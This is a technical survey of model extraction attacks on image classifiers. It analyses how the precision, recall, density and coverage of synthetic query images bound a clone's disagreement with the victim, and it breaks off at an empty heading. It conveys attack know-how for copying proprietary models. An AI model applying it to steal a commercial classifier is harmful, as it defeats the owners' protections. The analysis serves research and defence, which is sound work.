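# Precision and diversity of synthetic images as measures of attack quality in model extraction

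## Model extraction and the images it depends on

In model extraction, also called model stealing, someone copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The copier sends the model inputs, records its outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Image classifiers, which name the class a picture belongs to, are the most studied target. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, counted 97 papers on methods for copying a model's behaviour, of which 47 dealt with image classifiers.

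Zhuang (2025) points out in *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* that a good classifier takes private data, expert tuning and a great deal of computing power. The owner therefore has reason to keep it secret, but often lets anyone query it online for a fee to earn money from it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave an early account of this conflict between secrecy and public access in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained their own models on the Amazon and BigML prediction services and showed that they could reproduce them using queries alone.

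In model extraction, an attacker sends images to a classifier, the *victim model*, which returns a label for each one. The attacker then trains a *clone model* on the image-label pairs, as *Knockoff Nets* (2019) describes. (Other papers call the clone a substitute, surrogate, student or proxy.) The images sent are the *query set*, and the *query budget* is the maximum number the attacker may send. Apart from the clone's design and training, the attacker controls little besides the choice of images.

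The two main kinds of label are *hard labels*, which give only the victim's top class, and *soft labels*, which give the probability of every class. Shown a picture of a fox, a classifier with three classes might return "fox" as a hard label, or fox 0.55, dog 0.40, cat 0.05 as a soft label. The soft label also shows that the picture lies near the border between foxes and dogs, so the clone learns more from each query. Tramèr and colleagues found that withholding the probabilities did not stop extraction, but for some types of model their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. In *Stealix*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the victim returns only hard labels, because they consider this an effective defence that takes few resources.

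### The goal and what training actually minimises

A clone is useful to its maker if it behaves like the victim on the kind of image the victim is for. Call the distribution of such images the *victim distribution*, $P_V$. It might be satellite photographs of farmland and towns, or X-rays from a particular type of scanner. Write $V(x)$ for the class that the victim assigns to an image $x$, and $C(x)$ for the clone's class. The goal is then a clone that makes this probability small:

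$$\Pr_{x \sim P_V}\left[\,C(x) \neq V(x)\,\right]$$

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) states the goal in terms of how often the two models disagree on images drawn at random from the victim distribution.

The copier usually cannot compute that quantity, let alone minimise it. As *D-ADD* (2025) observes, attackers typically have little or no access to the victim's training data and fall back on surrogate or generated images. So training minimises a different average, over the $n$ images $q_1, \dots, q_n$ of the query set:

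$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(V(q_i),\, C(q_i)\big)$$

Here $V$ and $C$ stand for whatever outputs are available, including probabilities, and $L$ is a loss, a number that shrinks as the clone's output approaches the victim's. The loss replaces a count of disagreements because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. This substitution is routine in machine learning, but query images also replace images from the victim distribution, and that substitution can make the clone a poor copy of the victim.

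Suppose a road-sign classifier is used equally on daytime and nighttime photographs, but the query set contains only daytime ones. The finished clone disagrees with the victim on 2% of daytime images and 40% of nighttime images. Its average disagreement is then 2% on images like those in the query set but 21% over the victim distribution, and the training figures would not reveal the difference. If the query set were a random sample from the victim distribution, the two averages would differ only by the usual gap between training and test performance. How much more they can differ depends on the query images, which is why those images are measured. Precision measures whether the synthetic images look like the victim's, and recall measures how much of the victim's range they cover.

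How often two real models agree depends heavily on the images used to test them. Tramèr and colleagues already reported two error figures, one averaged over a test set and one over inputs drawn uniformly from all those the model accepts. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, give a starker example from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They set up far better conditions than most copiers would have, including access to the victim's own training images, and varied only the random choices made in training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on images of random pixels.

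The first of those figures comes from using the victim's own data as the query set, and the clone and victim still disagreed on more than 6% of test images. Using the same random seeds as the victim raised agreement only to 93.7%. A few points of disagreement are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of poor images.

### Clone accuracy and agreement

Researchers judge the finished clone on $N$ test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from the victim distribution, with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Oliynyk and colleagues set out the two standard measures. Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

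$$\text{clone accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(C(x_i)=y_i\big) \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(C(x_i)=V(x_i)\big)$$

The difference lies in the benchmark. As *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) puts it, accuracy takes the true label as the standard and agreement takes the victim's label, mistakes included. If the victim never erred the two would be identical. Suppose instead that it gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and compare three possible clones:

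| Clone | Right on the victim's 900 correct images | Right on the victim's 100 errors | Clone accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every answer of the victim | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Errs as often, on different images | 800 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Never errs | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

The top two clones have the same accuracy, but their agreement with the victim differs by 20 points. The flawless classifier is a worse copy than the one that repeats all the victim's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the aims of accuracy and agreement conflict whenever the victim is imperfect.

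In practice the conflict between accuracy and agreement is often small. On images that the victim classifies correctly, agreeing with it is the same as being right, so the gap between the two measures can never exceed the victim's error rate. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a victim with 95.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their best clone reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% agreement, and a much weaker one reached 53.35% and 53.61%, so the choice of measure hardly matters there. It could matter for the classifier of everyday scenes that Zhuang and colleagues trained on the PASCAL VOC dataset, which was right on only 82.7% of test images, so the gap could be as large as 17.3 points.

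Agreement on the victim's test images, which is one minus the disagreement, directly estimates the goal stated above. Accuracy is a less direct measure, but Oliynyk and colleagues found that papers report it most often. They recommend reporting both, and note that a clone's accuracy means little without the victim's. For example, 40% is a different result for a copy of an 83% classifier than for a copy of a 98% one. They also warn against comparing attacks that start from different knowledge. When they sorted the 47 papers by what the copier knows about the data, the outputs and the victim's architecture, none of the 24 categories held more than 11 papers, so most clone accuracies in this literature can't be compared fairly.

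Extraction papers, including those by Jagielski and by Oliynyk, use "fidelity" to mean agreement between two classifiers, the clone and the original. Researchers who study image generators use the same word for realism, meaning how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. A high value of one does not imply a high value of the other. Truong and colleagues queried a classifier of house-number photographs (the SVHN dataset) with completely random inputs, which have no realism, and the clone still classified over 84% of the real test images correctly. Calling the first property "agreement" and the second "precision" avoids the confusion.

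### Where the query images come from

Zhuang and colleagues sort attacks on image classifiers by the source of the query images, which can be existing photographs, images from a generator that the attacker trains from scratch, or images from a pre-trained text-to-image model.

Existing photographs have natural light and texture, and large public collections are enormously varied, but whether the pictures resemble those the victim was built to classify is a matter of luck. In the setting that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines, the copier samples from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, without knowing what the victim's classes mean. Many of those pictures will suit a victim that sorts everyday objects, but few will suit one that sorts medical scans. Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from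 CIFAR-100, which comes from the same parent collection, gave a clone with 93.5% accuracy, while house numbers gave at most 66.6% and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. Images of digits can vary widely without covering any of the frogs and lorries that the victim was built to recognise.

The copier can also do without photographs by using a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. The generator starts out untrained and learns alongside the clone. The method of Truong and colleagues trains the generator to produce images on which the victim and clone disagree, and trains the clone to remove the disagreement. Nothing in this procedure rewards realism, so there is no reason to expect the images to resemble the victim's. The images keep changing because an image is no longer useful once both models treat it alike. They therefore vary across the places where the two models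 differ, which need not be where the victim distribution lies.

This source of images requires many queries. Truong and colleagues used 20 million on CIFAR-10, or 400 for every image in its training set, and reached 0.92 of the victim's accuracy with soft labels. Zhuang and colleagues ran the same method with the same total number of queries on a CIFAR-10 victim that returned hard labels, and got a clone with 23.7% accuracy against the victim's 93.8%. Hard labels may not be the whole explanation. On two other datasets the method did little better than chance, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to a realistic interface rounding pixel values and so erasing the tiny changes to images that the method relies on. Still, the earlier result is a reason not to judge a query set by looks alone, because images made without any requirement to look realistic can produce a good clone if the victim's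 outputs are detailed enough and queries are nearly free.

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion are already trained on large collections of pictures and generate images from written prompts. Their output can look like a photograph from the first query, which is why Zhuang and colleagues could use 500 queries per class instead of millions. How closely the images resemble the *victim's* photographs depends on the prompt. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, prompts containing only class names didn't specify a view from above, and the model produced generic pictures of the named things. The images can also lack variety, since many images generated from one prompt may show the same narrow version of a class. On CIFAR-10, a clone trained on images from a single class-name prompt per class reached 27.4% accuracy, while one trained on images from many different prompts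 reached 49.6%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater diversity of their images, though they were comparing their own method with a rival.

Papers often describe attacks with generated images as "data-free", but Oliynyk and colleagues found that they use the term in two ways. Some mean that no real image plays any part in the attack, others only that no real image trains the clone. An attack with a pre-trained generator meets only the second, looser definition, because the generator carries over what it learned from its own training images. The label therefore covers both near-noise and convincing photographs. "Public photographs" is not much more informative. One experiment with that source produced clones that scored anywhere from 37.2% to 93.5%, so the images themselves have to be measured.

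### Who is in a position to measure

Evaluators and attackers can measure different things. An *evaluator* has images from the victim distribution, usually the victim's training or test set, and can compare the query images with them. An *attacker* has the query images and the victim's outputs for them. Only the evaluator can compute clone accuracy and agreement on test images, or precision, recall and other scores that compare synthetic images with the victim's. The attacker can count how often the victim predicts each class, check whether the clone reproduces the outputs it was trained on, or compute *prompt consistency*, the share of images from one prompt that the victim assigns to the intended class. Zhuang and colleagues introduced prompt consistency because the attacker cannot see the victim distribution and needs a substitute.

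In published research, the same people usually act as both attacker and evaluator. They train a victim on a public dataset (CIFAR-10 in 38 of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed), attack it, and then score the result with data that a real attacker would lack. This is a reasonable way to find out which images make good clones. It becomes misleading when researchers use an evaluator's score to tune the attack, because the attack then depends on knowledge that the attacker is assumed not to have. Oliynyk and colleagues note that when the victim is a commercial service, even a basic figure such as the clone's accuracy on the victim's original task can be impossible to measure.

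*Stealix* gives the attacker one real image per class, which provides some information about the victim's data distribution but far too little to estimate its spread. The victim's owner has both the private data and a record of incoming queries, and so could apply an evaluator's scores to a suspicious customer's images while the queries were still arriving.

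## Why resemblance and coverage should affect the clone

A copier trains the clone on images from a query distribution $Q$ but wants it to work on the victim distribution $P$ (written $P_V$ above). Whether low disagreement on $Q$ carries over to $P$ depends on how the two distributions overlap. Precision describes how much of $Q$ lies within $P$, and recall describes how much of $P$ is covered by $Q$. Both can be defined exactly, without estimation from samples.

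### Precision and recall as properties of distributions

The *support* of a distribution is the set of images it can produce at all. Precision is the share of $Q$ that falls on the support of $P$, and recall is the share of $P$ that falls on the support of $Q$:

$$\text{precision} = Q(\operatorname{supp} P) \qquad \text{recall} = P(\operatorname{supp} Q)$$

The road-sign classifier from the earlier example works half by day and half by night. If the query images are daytime photographs as varied as the victim's own, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Adding an equal number of cat pictures halves precision but does not change recall.

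Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) brought these quantities into the evaluation of image generators in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. A single number for the gap between two image sets, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can't distinguish poor image quality from poor coverage. They compared two generators of handwritten digits with almost the same FID. One drew convincing examples of only some digits, while the other drew poor examples that seemed to cover all ten.

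Support is a yes-or-no matter, and two distributions can share a support while putting their weight in very different places. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore gave a fuller definition. $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$ if some common component $\mu$ allows both distributions to split as follows:

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

Here $\nu_P$ is the part of $P$ that $Q$ misses and $\nu_Q$ is the part of $Q$ that is noise. Where $Q$ produces some kind of image too rarely, one can count the mismatch as missing coverage of that kind or as a surplus of everything else. Many pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ are therefore possible, and the best of them form a curve. Each positive number $\lambda$ gives one point on it:

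$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_x \min\big(\lambda P(x),\, Q(x)\big) \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Precision $\alpha$ rises to $Q(\operatorname{supp} P)$ as $\lambda$ grows, and recall $\beta$ rises to $P(\operatorname{supp} Q)$ as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, so the two support-based numbers are the extremes of the curve. At $\lambda = 1$, precision and recall both equal one minus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of images.

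Sajjadi and colleagues assumed a finite number of possible images. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) extends their curve to arbitrary distributions and shows that each point can also be read as a weighted sum of the two error rates of the best possible classifier for telling images of $P$ from images of $Q$. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) argues that the curve's extremes are enough to separate image quality from coverage, and estimates them from nearest neighbours among sample images. In *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) point out that most later scores also focus on the extremes.

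### A bound on the clone's disagreement

The overlap of $P$ and $Q$ limits how badly the clone can do. Let $E$ be the set of images on which clone and victim disagree, and write $D_P = P(E)$ for the disagreement on the victim distribution and $D_Q = Q(E)$ for the disagreement on the query distribution. Choose a positive number $w$, and let $S$ be the region where $P$ is at most $w$ times as dense as $Q$. Inside $S$, any set of images has at most $w$ times as much probability under $P$ as under $Q$. Outside $S$ nothing limits the disagreement, so the worst case is that the clone is wrong on every image there. Adding the two parts gives

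$$D_P = P(E \cap S) + P(E \setminus S) \;\le\; w\,D_Q + P(\text{outside } S)$$

The nearest published result comes from *domain adaptation*, the study of classifiers trained on one distribution (the source, here $Q$) and used on another (the target, here $P$). In *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015) proved a theorem about weighted votes among two-class classifiers. When one classifier holds all the votes, a limiting case of the theorem bounds the target error by the largest density ratio times the source error, plus the mass of the target outside the source's support. They count all of that mass as error because they see hardly any way to estimate the error there without further assumptions.

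Suppose the victim distribution consists of ten equally common kinds of image, and the clone disagrees with the victim on 5% of the query distribution. Half of set A's images fall outside the victim distribution, and the rest are spread evenly over eight of the ten kinds. Set B's images all fall within the victim distribution but are spread evenly over only three kinds. Within each kind, the queries vary as the victim's images do.

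| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share of $Q$ in each covered kind | 0.0625 | 0.333 |
| $w$ (0.1 divided by that share) | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| $w \times 0.05$ | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| Mass of $P$ outside $S$ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Upper bound on $D_P$ | 0.28 | 0.715 |

Half of set A is junk, yet its guarantee is far better. The same calculation works along the whole curve of Sajjadi and colleagues. If $Q$ has precision $\alpha$ at recall $\beta$, the disagreement on $\mu$ is at most $D_Q/\alpha$, because $\mu$ makes up a share $\alpha$ of $Q$. It follows that

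$$D_P \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,D_Q + (1-\beta)$$

The formula adds lost recall directly to the bound, whereas lost precision only multiplies a disagreement that training has already made small. Halving set A's precision to 0.25 would raise the bound from 0.28 to 0.36, while halving its recall to 0.4 would raise it to 0.64. Very low precision can still leave the bound with no guarantee, however, since set A's bound would reach 1 at a precision of 0.05.

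The "kinds" in this example are finer than classes. A generator that draws every frog from the same side against the same pond has covered only one kind of frog, so a query set can include all ten classes and still have low recall.

All these figures are upper bounds. Good overlap and low disagreement on the queries together guarantee a good clone, but the bounds don't rule out a good clone when overlap is poor, so Set B could still produce the better one.

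### How far the premises hold

The 5% in the example is disagreement on *fresh* queries, meaning images from $Q$ that the clone has not trained on. Disagreement on the training queries can't be used instead, because a large network can memorise the victim's answers and bring that figure close to zero. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending against extraction, bounds the difference between the average loss on $n$ sampled queries and the average over the whole distribution. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the other grows with the flexibility of the models involved. Bounds of this type tend to be numerically loose for large networks, according to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023). Holding back some of the queries and testing the clone on them is simpler.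 With 500 held-back images, a measured disagreement of 5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and multiplying by set A's factor $w$ raises this to 1.6 points.

An experiment by Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* shows how much fresh-query disagreement can matter. They trained clones of a CIFAR-10 victim on random portions of the victim's own training images. A clone trained on a tenth of the images reached 79.21% accuracy and one trained on half reached 92.09%, compared with the victim's 95.54%. A random portion comes from the same distribution as the whole, so precision and recall are 1 in both cases and the bound reduces to $D_P \le D_Q$. The 13-point difference between the clones is due to the number of images, which neither score measures.

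A generator that trains alongside the clone complicates this premise, because its $Q$ keeps moving towards images on which the clone and victim still disagree. Its new queries are deliberately hard, so $D_Q$ may overstate how often the clone errs on ordinary images.

The assumption that the clone is wrong on all uncovered inputs is much too pessimistic, because networks extrapolate. Truong and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 victim with handwritten digits, which had practically no overlap with the victim distribution. The bound therefore allowed for a clone that was always wrong, but their best clone was right more than three times as often as random guessing would be.

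Shafran and colleagues use a toy case to explain why extrapolation can work. Their victim divides a plane into two classes along a straight line through the origin, and its task covers only the range from 20 to 80 on the horizontal axis. A copier who fits a line needs to find only the slope, and points outside that range work as well as points inside, so the clone can be perfect even when recall is zero. They then bend the boundary only outside the range. A copier who doesn't know the task's limits now has to fit 5 numbers, or 9 after further bends, and the minimum number of queries rises from 2 to 6 and then to 10.

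They also tried a version of this on real classifiers. A modified victim returned its normal outputs when its confidence was high, and otherwise returned plausible outputs unrelated to its true class boundaries. Clones that relied on off-target queries lost accuracy, ending up about as accurate as clones that had used no such queries, and sometimes less accurate. A clone can therefore extrapolate only if the victim follows the same rules off target as on target, and neither precision nor recall measures whether it does.

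Cheng and colleagues handle uncovered images differently, through distance. Their theorem limits the difference between the victim-clone loss on real images and on generated ones to

$$2\rho L \cdot W_1(P, Q)$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance one must move the images of $Q$ to turn them into those of $P$. The constants $\rho$ and $L$ limit how fast the loss and the two models' outputs can change. Under this bound a near miss costs little, while under a strict reading of support it costs as much as a wild one. Experiment favours some kind of gradation: Truong and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images with pictures from other datasets, and clone accuracy fell as the blend moved away from CIFAR-10. The weak point is $L$. Imperceptible changes can flip an image classifier's answer, so $L$ may be enormous and the bound empty. Cheng and colleagues also argue that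 a defence which widens the distance makes the victim harder to copy, but a higher ceiling on the loss does not prove a higher loss.

Support-based precision and recall can also overrate a query set because they ignore how thinly it samples a region. Suppose set C has 99.9% of its images in one of the ten kinds and 0.1% spread over the other nine. Its precision and recall are both 1, a better result than set A's or set B's, although 1,000 queries would contain about one image from outside the main kind. Even uniformly random pixels have a recall of exactly 1, because they can in principle form any picture.

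The density-ratio bound does not have this defect. Including the nine neglected kinds in $S$ would require $w$ to be 900, which makes the bound useless. Leaving them out gives a bound of 0.905, worse than for either of the other sets. The curve also shows the problem with set C, whose precision and recall are only 0.101 at $\lambda = 1$. Anyone who reports only the extremes of the curve needs another way to guard against thin sampling.

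Off-target images also use up the query budget. The example left out this effect because it assumed the same 5% disagreement for both sets. Out of 1,000 queries, set A has about 62 images for each kind it covers and set B has 333, so set A's clone would probably disagree with the victim more often. Even so, its disagreement on fresh queries could rise to 32% before its bound became as bad as set B's. In more extreme cases, off-target images can use up almost the whole budget. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the region relevant to a CIFAR-10 classifier. At that rate, 20 million random queries would contain about two useful ones.

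A copier can learn something about the victim's class boundaries even from off-target images, but these add little once it has good images. When Shafran and colleagues gave a copier half of the CIFAR-10 training set and filled the other half of the budget from other sources, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points.

### Differences that a classifier can see

The density-ratio bound counts every difference between $P$ and $Q$, including those that don't affect any classifier's output. If a generator left the same faint pattern in the corner of every picture, and no real photograph had that pattern, the supports would be disjoint. Precision and recall would therefore both be zero and the bound would be 1, even if the corner affected neither model's output.

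Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, raised this objection to total variation distance. They called it "overly strict" because it takes in every possible set of images, when the only sets that matter are those on which classifiers of the relevant type can make errors. It is also impossible to estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their alternative starts from a class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, which in model extraction would be everything that the clone's network could become through training. For any two members $h$ and $h'$, one compares how often they disagree on $P$ with how often they disagree on $Q$. The largest difference over all pairs is the *discrepancy*:

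$$\Delta = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big|$$

(Ben-David and colleagues define their $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence as twice this quantity and halve it again in the bound.) Now let $h^*$ be the member of $\mathcal{H}$ that best imitates the victim on both distributions together, and let $\epsilon^*$ be its disagreement with the victim on $P$ plus its disagreement on $Q$. Wherever clone and victim disagree, $h^*$ must differ from at least one of them. That allows a detour through $h^*$:

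$$\begin{aligned} D_P &\le \Pr_P[C \neq h^*] + \Pr_P[h^* \neq V] \\ &\le \Pr_Q[C \neq h^*] + \Delta + \Pr_P[h^* \neq V] \\ &\le D_Q + \Pr_Q[V \neq h^*] + \Delta + \Pr_P[h^* \neq V] \;=\; D_Q + \Delta + \epsilon^* \end{aligned}$$

The middle step moves from $P$ to $Q$ and adds the term $\Delta$. In ordinary domain adaptation, $\epsilon^*$ can be large because the correct labels may follow different rules in the two distributions. In extraction, the same victim labels all the data, so $\epsilon^*$ is large only if the clone's network is too weak to imitate the victim. If the network could match the victim exactly, $\epsilon^*$ is zero.

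This argument does not require the query images to look real. Suppose the victim is a road-sign classifier, and that it and every member of $\mathcal{H}$ respond only to a sign's outline, colours and symbol. The copier sends flat cartoons of signs, in which outlines, colours and symbols occur in the same combinations and proportions as in the victim's photographs. The cartoons are easy to tell from photographs, and precision and recall are both zero. But any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree as often on the cartoons as on the photographs, so $\Delta$ is zero, and a clone that disagrees with the victim on 2% of cartoons will also disagree with it on 2% of photographs.

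Convincing photographs can be worse queries. If they show signs only by day and $\mathcal{H}$ contains classifiers that respond to darkness, some pair of classifiers may agree on every daytime image and disagree on every nighttime one, which makes $\Delta$ at least 0.5. The clone's quality depends on whether the queries vary in the ways that the classifiers respond to, so unrealistic images can still produce good clones.

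The discrepancy is less useful as a number to calculate. Modern networks are so flexible that $\mathcal{H}$ is likely to contain a pair that agrees on all cartoons and disagrees on all photographs, which makes $\Delta$ equal to 1. Ben-David and colleagues show that such divergences can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. If the region where some pair in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees separates synthetic from real images with 10% error on each side, $\Delta$ is at least 0.8. Rosenfeld and Garg report that these bounds are often intractable to evaluate and usually vacuous in real settings. The cartoon example avoided these problems only because its $\mathcal{H}$ was so restricted.

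One remedy is to consider fewer pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory from two classes to many and defined a discrepancy in which one classifier stays fixed. With the victim as the fixed classifier, it becomes

$$\Delta_V = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Big(\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\neq V(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq V(x)]\Big)$$

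$\Delta_V$ is the largest amount by which any possible clone could do worse on the victim's images than on the queries, so $D_P \le D_Q + \Delta_V$. This bound has no $\epsilon^*$ term and doesn't require the clone's network to be able to match the victim. It also describes more directly what a good query set does, which is to rule out clones that do well on the queries but badly on the victim's images. However, the supremum includes clones that no training run would produce.

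Rosenfeld and Garg instead fix the trained classifier, which in extraction would be the clone. They then train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the fixed classifier on the source images and disagree with it on the target images. If the critic disagrees little on the target images, they infer that the true labels probably also differ little from the fixed classifier's predictions. This assumes that disagreement with the fixed classifier rises no more from source to target for the true labels than for the critic. They limit the critic to simple functions of features a network has already learned, which keeps the resulting bound on target error from becoming vacuous. The bound held almost without exception on a wide range of image benchmarks, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

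Those tests concerned ordinary classifiers under changing conditions, so their success may not carry over to clones trained on synthetic queries. The search for a critic can also underestimate the discrepancy. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that this makes the bound look tighter while the true error may exceed it. Rosenfeld and Garg state that bounding error under a change of distribution is impossible without assumptions.

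Computing the discrepancies also requires images from $P$, which only an evaluator has. An evaluator who can query the victim could directly measure the finished clone's agreement with it and would not need a bound. For that evaluator, the theory is more useful for explaining why one query set produced a better clone than another.

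## Precision, recall, density and coverage measured on image samples

An evaluator has only finite sets of real and synthetic images, with no formula for either distribution. Applied literally to these sets, the support-based definitions would almost always give zero, because two images practically never match pixel for pixel. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for how close a synthetic image must be to the real ones to count as lying in their region. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues proposed one in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, and density, coverage and many later scores are variations on it.

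### Balls around images

The method has four steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic images and pass them all through a pre-trained neural network, which turns each image into a vector of features.
2. For each real image, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real images, and draw a ball of that radius around it. Together, the balls approximate the region that the victim distribution occupies.
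3. Count the synthetic images that fall inside at least one real ball. Their share of the synthetic set is the precision.
4. Swap the two sets. Draw a ball around each synthetic image, reaching its $k$-th nearest synthetic neighbour, and count the real images that fall inside at least one. Their share of the real set is the recall.

Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the features of the real images and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ for those of the synthetic ones. Let $B(x_i)$ be the ball around a real image and $B(y_j)$ the ball around a synthetic one. Then

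$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big(y_j \in B(x_i)\text{ for some } i\big) \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(x_i \in B(y_j)\text{ for some } j\big)$$

The balls are small where images are close together and large where images are sparse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with a known answer. The real points came from five clusters. The synthetic points covered one cluster, then two, and so on up to ten, and the last five clusters had no real counterpart. Recall rose as the synthetic points covered more of the real clusters, and stayed at 1 once they covered all five. Precision stayed at 1 until the synthetic points spread beyond the real clusters, and then equalled the share of synthetic points in real clusters.

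Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements that use only the real balls:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(y_j \in B(x_i)\big) \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(y_j \in B(x_i)\text{ for some } j\big)$$

Density counts how many balls around real images contain each synthetic image, whereas precision records only whether at least one does. Dividing by $k$ makes the ideal value 1, though density can be higher. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains a synthetic image. It has the same purpose as recall, but the real images set the size of the balls.

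Nearest-neighbour precision and recall estimate the two ends of the precision-recall curve. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) also places coverage at the recall end.

### A worked example with one outlier

Suppose the network produces a single feature, so that each image is a point on a line. The real images lie at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, which could be two classes of three images each. The synthetic images lie at 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. With $k = 1$, every real image has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the real balls are the intervals from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 9 to 11, 10 to 12 and 11 to 13. The synthetic images are closer together, so their balls together span only 0.3 to 1.7. The last column of the table adds a junk image at 30.

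| | Four synthetic images | With an outlier at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 4/4 = 1 | 4/5 |
| Recall | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Density | 8/4 = 2 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Coverage | 3/6 = 1/2 | 3/6 = 1/2 |

Without the outlier, all four synthetic images lie in real balls, so precision is 1. Each lies in exactly two, so density is 2. Recall is 1/6 because the synthetic balls span 0.3 to 1.7, and the only real image in that range is the one at 1. The real images at 0 and 2 lie just outside the synthetic balls, but their own balls also contain synthetic images, so coverage is 1/2.

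The outlier's nearest synthetic neighbour, at 1.4, is 28.6 away. The outlier's ball therefore runs from 1.4 to 58.6 and contains the real images at 2, 10, 11 and 12. Recall rises to 5/6 and now includes every real image in the second class, although no synthetic image is near them. Precision falls because the outlier lies outside every real ball. Density falls because the same eight hits are now averaged over five synthetic images. Coverage doesn't change because the real balls stay the same and the outlier is in none of them.

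Adding a second junk image at 31 would bring recall back down to 1/6, because the two outliers would be each other's nearest neighbours and their balls would have a radius of only 1.

The same thing happens with real generators. Naeem and colleagues took faces and bedrooms generated by StyleGAN and set aside the images farthest from their neighbours, which tended to be distorted. Adding these outliers back raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, relative to its value without them, but raised coverage by less than 2%.

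### Outliers among the real images

A single outlier among the real images can inflate precision. If the victim's data included an image at 30, its ball would stretch from 12 to 48, and any generated image in that range would count as precise, however poor. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discard the larger half of the balls when they score the realism of a single image, but they keep them all for precision because they expected few generated images to land in the sparse regions. Density reduces the effect of outliers because an image inside only one such ball contributes $1/k$ instead of 1.

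Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, report a case in which neither safeguard works. They scored 13 generators trained on CIFAR-10, using 50,000 images from each and $k = 5$. ResFlow had the highest density, 2.47, yet 48,373 of the 50,000 balls around real images contained none of its images. The 434 balls that held more than 100 synthetic images each, fewer than 1% of the total, accounted for over 90% of the score. Four balls held more than 10,000 each and were centred on a nearly all-grey ship, a camouflaged cat, a horse that seems to have two legs and a toy ship on a stand.

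When Salvy and colleagues capped every radius at the median radius, density fell to 0.00 for ResFlow and the other four generators that had scored above 1. The remaining eight generators dropped from between 0.55 and 0.66 to between 0.06 and 0.22. Before the cap, density had ranked the five worst generators highest, so an evaluator who sees a value well above 1 should check which real images produce it before taking it as a sign of quality.

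### Choosing $k$

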